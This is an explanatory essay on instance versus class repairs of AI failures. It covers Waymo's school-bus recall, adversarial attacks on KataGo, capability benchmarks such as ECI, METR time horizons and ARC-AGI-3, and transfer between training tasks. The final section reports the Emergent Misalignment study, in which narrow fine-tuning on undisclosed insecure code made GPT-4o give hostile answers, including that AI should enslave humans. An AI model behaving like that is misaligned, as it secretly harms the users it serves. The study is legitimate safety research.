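A software update caused the fault, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. The update, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drove on with the bus's stop arm still out.

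On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Officials judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while looking into a rise in such incidents. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix in every affected car. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

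School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing cars. By early December, the school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars (Michigan Public, 2025). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the district told NHTSA that five incidents occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have received the fix yet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at the start and end of the school day, and Waymo refused.

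On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which put the November fix on the official record. Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated them, so the recall included no new software.

In December the district also provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session in which Waymo collected data with two of its cars. A district official told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" after the session, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January 2026 the district's count of violations had reached 24, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. At a Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was evaluating each incident and had already added some further fixes, The Verge Today reported. Nothing public shows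 whether Waymo used the session's data to train its software, used it for testing, or only studied it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after 17 November 2025, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

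### Counts without rates

Most incidents could have come after the fix even if it made them less frequent, because the period after it was much longer. About nine weeks passed between the arrival of the faulty software and the end of the rollout. The query came nearly a year later, after roughly 36 more weeks of school. Suppose there were 10 incidents before the fix and 20 after it. Two thirds would have come after the fix, but the number per school week would have halved, from 1.1 to about 0.56.

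The number of buses the cars met must have changed too. Waymo's whole fleet had grown to at least 3,791 cars by May 2026, judging by The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026), although the query covers only 2,895. Reporting probably improved as well, because the first news stories gave school districts, police and Waymo itself more reason to look for violations.

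The true figures could also be much worse than in the example. With 190 incidents after the fix instead of 20, the weekly number would have risen almost fivefold. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA treats the total as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth. The agency may be able to. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the number needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

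Austin's counts give little sign of an immediate improvement. The city recorded five more violations in about six weeks, which included some school holidays. That is not clearly a slower rate than the earlier 19 since the start of the school year. If Waymo has had no citations since March, that would be a big change from the autumn, when Austin alone documented about one violation a week. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and many buses elsewhere have no cameras.

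In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Koopman argues that Waymo's cars do much worse than human drivers around school buses. He estimates 12 violations per 100 Waymo cars in Austin (24 violations for about 200 cars), compared with about 1 per 100 for human drivers. But robotaxis spend far more of the day on the road than private cars, so each one meets more buses, and the comparison doesn't show which kind of driver is worse per encounter.

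Koopman also cites a district official's figure that about 98% of drivers who received a school bus violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since a fleet of 200 cars has many more chances to repeat a violation than one driver does. But all the cars run the same software, so a correction that works should reach all of them at once.

### More than one cause

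*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) reconstructs one of the January incidents. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out.

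The car had stopped correctly and moved again after a person answered its query incorrectly. The fault that Waymo fixed in November worked differently, so this incident doesn't show that the fix failed at what it was designed to do. The query does suggest that the software had low confidence in its reading of the bus's lights. In March the NTSB was still working to determine the probable cause of this incident and similar ones.

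There is good reason to doubt that one fault explains all the incidents. Koopman notes that in many of the videos the cars never visibly slowed down, whereas Waymo's recall describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then set off again. Koopman also counts the recall as a second failed repair, which is too harsh, because it covered the same software update as the first.

### A ring of stones

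Researchers can study failed repairs more closely in the board game Go, where they can replay a failure thousands of times. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the attacker, solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games, although it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from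 the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker had stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo, and it began to win again with slightly different rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did the same with two later versions of KataGo, which had at least twice as much practice on ring positions.

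| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

The search column gives roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. More search makes it harder to beat. The 65% win rate in the table fell to 27% when the December 2023 version searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI. This makes the May 2023 results more striking, because the retrained attacker won nearly half its games against a much stronger opponent than the one that had shut out the original attacker.

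Perhaps 0.08% of practice games was too few. Tseng and colleagues used a larger share in nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the repaired KataGo. At the end, KataGo reliably beat every earlier attacker. But the ninth attacker still won 42% of its games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

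The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It found yet another ring and won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%, so the nine rounds had provided some protection.

Human players see little difference between these rings and find them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

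The reason it didn't learn this is less certain. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large groups. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* describes such a rule, in which information about the empty points next to a group passes from stone to stone, and estimates that it would work in more than 99.9% of cases. If the stones form a ring, the information could presumably travel all the way round and be counted again. Such positions are very rare, so ordinary practice games rarely correct the rule.

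Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by building a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that directly relates distant parts of the board. It still lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker, so reliance on local patterns can't be the whole explanation. A later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), reports that combining a transformer with a network that works on local patterns handles circular groups better. Tseng and colleagues describe a similar design as more robust but still vulnerable.

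### Fixing a case and fixing its kind

An instance repair corrects the logged case and close copies of it, while a class repair corrects every case that would fail for the same reason. Suppose the shop corrects the routing of "my parcel never came and I want my money back", and its program learns that the words "money back" mean refunds. The logged message and many others like it now go to the right team, but "the box is lost, so please reverse the charge" may still go to deliveries.

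Running the logged messages again can't reveal the difference. Even a held-out test may miss it if nearly all the customers in the test happen to write "money back". The shop needs new variants, written after the repair is finished, that change details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, while the customer still wants a refund. If the program does as well on the variants as on the logged messages, the repair probably covers the class, at least within the range of the variants. In May 2023, KataGo lost no games to the old attack but many to a new one, which is the pattern an instance repair produces in such a test.

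KataGo learned to beat eight earlier attackers and still often lost to the ninth, so the number of variants a system has learned to handle is weak evidence by itself. The effort needed to find the next failure is more informative. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker needed more computing power for each gain in win rate after KataGo's repair than before it, which suggests progress even though the attack still worked.

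The same pattern turned up in a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained an attacker to find the program's weak points and then retrained the program. Successful attacks at the main weak point fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

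Repairing a whole class of errors is easier when someone can state the class exactly. Before discovering the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. Nobody has found an equally simple rule for the ring attack.

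These experiments probably exaggerate how often an instance repair would fail in everyday use. The attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked and trained solely to find a weakness, whereas the shop's customers aren't trying to confuse its program. Waymo's cars aren't under attack either, but a large fleet meets so many school buses that it will come across unusual combinations by chance.

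For Waymo, the relevant class of errors includes every way a car might pass a stopped school bus. The November fix dealt with one of them. The December session could show how the software responds to different makes of bus and patterns of lights, but it was unlikely to reproduce the events of 12 January, when other drivers ignored the bus and a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. A test of the whole system would have to vary the traffic and the remote assistant's replies as well as the bus.

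Until a class repair is ready, a developer can keep the system out of situations where it fails. In 2026, after problems around construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes, according to a later recall report from NHTSA (2026). The company began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

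## What general capability means and how its growth is measured

A Go program that learned to defend every possible ring of stones would still play only Go. To find out whether AI systems are becoming more capable in general, researchers have to test them on many tasks and combine the results. The simplest way is to average the results, but an average doesn't show how the gains are spread across tasks.

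Suppose two systems, A and B, each score 40 out of 100 on ten different tasks. A year later, A scores 90 on one task and still 40 on the other nine, while B scores 45 on all ten. Both now average 45, but there is much stronger evidence that B has improved on an eleventh task that neither system has tried. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each improved task counts as a success, the rule gives B an 11 in 12 chance of having improved on the new task, and A a 2 in 12 chance.

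The rule treats the eleventh task as a random draw from the same pool as the other ten. If all ten were maths tests, B's record would be weak evidence about contract law. B's scores also wouldn't show whether its developers had trained it on each of the ten tasks separately. If they had, B would have made ten narrow gains, with little reason to expect an eleventh.

### One number for many tests

Real models look more like B. A model that beats another at maths will usually beat it at coding and science questions too. People who score well on one mental test also tend to score well on others, which is why a single IQ figure can summarise their results. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly combines models' scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

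A plain average wouldn't work, because different models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a formula from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch uses only the scores to find the values of C, D and α that best fit all of them. This is possible because some models were tested on several benchmarks, and their scores show how hard each benchmark is compared with the others.

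The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on that scale. The table shows what those numbers mean for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. The two benchmarks are about equally difficult (D ≈ 145) but have different slopes. The results in the last row are calculated by applying the formula to GPT-6 Astra's index score, not measured.

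| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 84% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models well around 145 on Epoch's index but is nearly useless at 166, where every strong model scores close to 100%. Because the index combines many benchmarks, Epoch can still track progress after individual tests stop being informative.

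The top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate at 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in late October that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind at 166. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Small differences like this are normal because Epoch re-estimates every score when new results come in.

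A single score hides how much a model's ability varies between fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A specialised model can excel in its own field and still get a low ECI. Developers can also train models with particular benchmarks in mind, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others.

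A bigger problem for the question of general capability is that a common factor doesn't show why scores rise together. The formula fits equally well whether scores in maths, code and science rise together because some shared ability improved or because every large developer pays for training in all three each year.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

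### Tasks measured in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it often finishes them much faster than the person would.

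To measure a horizon, METR pays experts to do each task and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the horizon, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon that completes 80% of 20-minute tasks should, on this curve, complete about 20% of 12-hour tasks, since both lengths differ from two hours by a factor of six. The formula is Epoch's in another form, with the logarithm of h as the capability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. The difference is that METR gets the difficulty from human working time, while Epoch infers it from how AI models score.

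The curve describes averages, and results on individual tasks follow it less closely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its success depended heavily on something other than task length.

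According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low.

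Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been very small or very large. The estimates had become imprecise because METR was running out of hard tasks. It had enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of those took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

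METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker where tasks needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

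METR's growth rate is more trustworthy than its horizons. If every human completion time in the data were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) confirmed this by repeating the analysis under different assumptions. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend.

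Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, multiplying task length by the same factor might not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is nearly four doublings. Raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than raising it from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

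The choice of scale also affects how dramatic progress looks. When Epoch launched its index, 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months. This progress appears as a straight line on Epoch's chart but as an exponential curve on METR's if the vertical axis shows hours. The doubling time stays constant in both cases, whereas most models of an intelligence explosion assume that it shrinks.

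The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that time horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Its human completion times come from people new to the project, so they reflect a contractor's first attempt more than the work of someone who knows the code.

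Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes the horizons badly misleading about real work. Naam converted models' ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published for their own research tasks. The converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The conversion is an extrapolation, and the 80% level is sensitive to bad tasks. If a fifth of the requests that staff give a model are impossible or too vague, the model can't succeed on more than 80% of them, however capable it is. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of somebody's job.

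### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Epoch and METR both measure what a model can do after training. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet called this "skill" and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. A system is more efficient if it needs less practice and built-in knowledge. Someone who plays a new card game well after two rounds shows more intelligence in this sense than someone who needs two thousand, even if they end up equally good.

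A developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at a task without making it intelligent. If the training examples cover the task densely enough, nearly every new case will be close to one the system has already seen. The memorising program in Hutter's model of learning curves is an extreme case, since enough messages will bring its error rate arbitrarily close to zero. By Chollet's standard, the number of corrections the shop's program needed matters as much as its final error rate.

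Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to make it hard to score well through extra training alone. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. But *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how a developer could get round this in the first two versions. A model invents puzzles in the same style and attempts them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model has practised on so much of the range of possible puzzles that it has little left to work out during the test.

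The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or the name of the test.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. They also checked whether a single program could solve two of the games with less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

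Only 25 games are public. Another 110 are private, and they are harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This does not show that a typical person can finish them all.

The score depends on the number of moves. For each completed level, it is

(human moves / AI moves)²

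with a cap for an AI that is much faster than the human baseline. An AI that takes ten times as many moves as the baseline gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero.

### From under 1% to 70%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. A system could get that score by finishing only the easy first level of every five-level game, using three to four times as many moves as the human baseline. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). Its successor scored higher, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

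| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

A system that finished every level with 19% more moves than the baseline would score 70.3%, which is close to human performance.

The adapted setup accounts for the last 30 points, since the model is the same in both columns. In an earlier experiment, researchers at Duke University studied a few of the public games, then built software around Opus 4.6 to help it play. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. An adapter that only lets a model keep its notes between moves gives it no information about the games, but one that contains advice on how to play them would be targeted preparation,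 and the score would partly measure the work of the engineers who wrote it.

The rise on the standard setup is harder to explain away, but targeted preparation could have contributed to it too. A developer can't train on the private test games, but it can build thousands of similar games and train on those. The public games show the format, and a program can check whether a player has won, so games of this kind are well suited to RL.

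The rise can be compared indirectly with general progress. Under Epoch's formula, going from 0.5% to 70.3% requires α(C − D) to increase by about 6.2. At 14 points a year, the best models would have gained about 9 ECI points between March and November. For that gain alone to explain the rise, ARC-AGI-3 would need a slope of about 0.66, three times that of the original ARC-AGI. This indicates that performance on these games improved much faster than on the average benchmark.

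That something could be preparation, or it could be a real ability that other benchmarks barely test, such as exploring an unfamiliar place. The scoring also makes the curve steeper, because halving the number of moves quadruples the credit for a level, and a player who can't pass one level earns nothing for those after it. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called GPT-6 Astra a "meaningful step change" in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. OpenAI published his comment in its announcement of the model, though Kamradt's organisation ran the test.

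A better test would use new games that look and work differently, written after the model's training had finished. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70% on those too, it would have learned something general about unfamiliar games, even if OpenAI had trained it on many practice games. If it fell to 10%, most of the rise would have come from preparation. This applies the test for a class repair to a whole kind of task. OpenAI could also train two copies of a model, one with practice games and one without, and compare their scores. Without tests like these, the share of the rise that comes from preparation is unknown.

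### Paid projects

Preparation matters less if the test consists of work that people want done. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced such a test, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

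This rise, unlike the one on ARC-AGI-3, is about what we'd expect from general progress. The same calculation gives a slope of roughly 0.22, almost exactly that of the original ARC-AGI. The index doesn't measure learning efficiency, and a developer could raise an agent's score by training it on similar projects. That wouldn't matter to a client, but it would make the score a worse guide to how the agent would do in a new profession. The best agent still fails at more than half of the projects.

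General capability has been growing fast. The doubts about scales and preparation make the rate uncertain, but models now do many kinds of work that they couldn't do a year or two ago. It is still unclear what drives the growth. If developers have to train for each new ability separately, as B's developers may have done with its ten tasks, each one will need its own data. If training on some tasks also improves others, models will gain some new abilities without specific training.

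## Whether training on one task improves others

Researchers measure transfer by testing a model on many tasks, training it on one kind, and then testing it on all of them again. Performance on the untrained tasks can improve or get worse. Most published experiments train on mathematics or code, because a program can check the answers.

### Mathematics, code and everything else

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 openly available models that other teams had trained by RL, and compared each with the model it started from. They used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medical, legal and financial questions. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the other fields.

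The results varied too much for these averages to mean much. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own field. Outside it, three models lost between 23 and 28 points each, while the other fifteen gained 1.3 points on average. The median change for all 18 was a loss of about 2.5 points. Two of the models came from the same project, which trains models on coding problems they generate themselves. The version with 7 billion weights gained 30 points on code but lost 23 elsewhere, while the version with 14 billion gained about 25 points on code and 24 elsewhere.

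Some of these swings probably have little to do with reasoning. After training on finance, one model dropped from 3.3% to 1.3% on medical questions with three possible answers. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model must usually have failed to answer in the required form both before and after training, as Llama 3.2-3B did at first with science questions.

The results are clearer when split by field. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics. But models trained on either or both did not improve on the knowledge questions, with an average change of −0.3 points. Hu and colleagues think this is because mathematics and code both proceed by exact steps, whereas legal and medical questions require wide knowledge and judgement about ambiguous facts.

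The 18 models differed in their data and training methods, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They used RL to train three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. Training on mathematics helped with code, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with the knowledge questions. Training on knowledge questions made the model better at mathematics but worse at the knowledge questions themselves, which would be odd if it was learning to reason about law and medicine and then applying this to mathematics.

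The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. When the researchers repeated the training with Llama 3.2-3B, that model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They emphasise that the gap between the two changes was about 5 points both times. For general capability, though, it matters more that performance outside mathematics fell in the first model and rose slightly in the second.

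Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, by RL on mathematics. The models improved steadily on four mathematics benchmarks that were outside the training data and ranged from school-level to hard competition problems. Their scores on code and science barely moved. On logic puzzles, some larger models got worse, especially those with 14 billion weights.

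The code test had 164 problems, and the science and puzzle tests had 200 each. A score near 50% on 200 questions is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so these tests could easily miss a gain of two or three points.

The training method may explain some of the disagreement. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. They then trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Those trained with reinforcement learning (RL) generalised well to other fields, while those fine-tuned on worked solutions often lost general abilities. This fits the evidence that training a model on its own attempts changes fewer unrelated answers. But RL alone doesn't ensure that improvement carries over to other fields, because all 18 models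 in *Breaking Barriers* had been trained with RL and 12 of them got worse outside their own field.

### One mistake in four settings

Weak transfer between mathematics and law is not very surprising, because the two are far apart. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) studied transfer between tasks that test the same skill. Suppose the rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is the right choice. If someone then withdraws B's priority, B is still the right choice because of the score.

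Ten open models nearly always answered the first question correctly. After one of the reasons for the answer was withdrawn, they were right 93% of the time when the answer should change, but only 47% of the time when it should stay the same. In the latter cases, they often dropped the answer even though another reason still supported it.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned five of the models on 1,000 examples of the candidate task, which largely fixed the mistake there. They then tested the models for the same mistake on FOLIO and ProofWriter, which contain logic problems in ordinary language, and on bAbI, where the model must keep track of a changing situation. For comparison, they also trained models directly on each of these three settings. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

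| Setting | Answer should stay: trained on this setting | Answer should stay: trained on candidates | Answer should change: trained on this setting | Answer should change: trained on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +6.0 | +2.3 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +2.0 | +33.7 | +2.6 |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +5.8 | +44.7 | +5.1 |

Averaged over both kinds of case, direct training gained 34 points and training on candidates gained 3, so roughly a tenth of the improvement carried over. Even less of the skill may have carried over. On FOLIO, the models kept more of the answers they should have kept, but also failed more often to change the ones they should have changed. One small model, Gemma3-4B, gained 23 points on answers it should have kept and lost 12 on answers it should have changed. It had probably become less likely to change its answers, rather than learned to check the remaining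 evidence.

The models learned to avoid the mistake mostly in the setting where they had practised, much as KataGo learned to defend particular rings of stones. A person who understood the mistake would presumably avoid it in all four settings.

### Better mathematics from legal training

The most encouraging result for transfer comes from law. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three models for Chinese legal work, built on Qwen3 base models. The last stage of training was RL on legal tasks only. The models had to recite statutes, find the ones that applied to a case, answer questions about cases, predict judgments and draft documents. The researchers tested each model before and after this stage on school-level mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500) and Chinese exam questions from many subjects (C-Eval).

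| Test | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.0% → 49.6% | 77.7% → 81.4% | 83.7% → 85.9% |
| MATH500 | 26.8% → 33.6% | 61.0% → 63.8% | 65.6% → 73.2% |
| C-Eval | 38.8% → 46.7% | 59.4% → 62.1% | 65.0% → 70.7% |

All nine scores rose. C-Eval includes some law, so part of its increase may not be transfer, but the two mathematics tests contain no law. After its legal training, the largest model solved 38 more of the 500 competition problems in MATH500, a gain of 7.6 points that is unlikely to be chance. Its score on a Chinese legal exam rose less, by 6.0 points.

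Li and colleagues call this their most surprising finding. They suggest that legal analysis teaches a model strict, step-by-step logic that it can use on other tasks. The result is consistent with *Breaking Barriers*, where training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics.

Elicitation could also explain the improvement. The largest LegalOne model scored 65.6% on competition problems in mathematics before its legal RL. Qwen3-4B, a standard model from the same family with half as many weights, scored 94.5% on similar problems in its "thinking" mode, so the LegalOne model was probably using only part of the mathematical ability its base model could support. Any RL that rewarded it for reasoning carefully and finishing with a clear answer might have brought out more of that ability, since Wang, Yang and colleagues got a large gain on MATH500 without rewarding right answers.

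To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to give another copy of the model the same amount of RL on something unrelated to law, which they didn't do. If that copy improved as much in mathematics, the legal reasoning wasn't the cause. A user would benefit from the higher score either way, but gains from elicitation would run out sooner.

### Narrow training and broad changes in behaviour

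Narrow training can change how a model behaves in situations very different from its training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without disclosing them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were hostile or harmful, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

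The researchers also trained a version on the same code, but with the user asking for insecure code for a computer security class. This version did not become hostile, so the faulty code alone did not cause the hostility. Perhaps the first set of examples made the model more like an assistant that secretly harms its users, and such an assistant would also give bad answers about other things.

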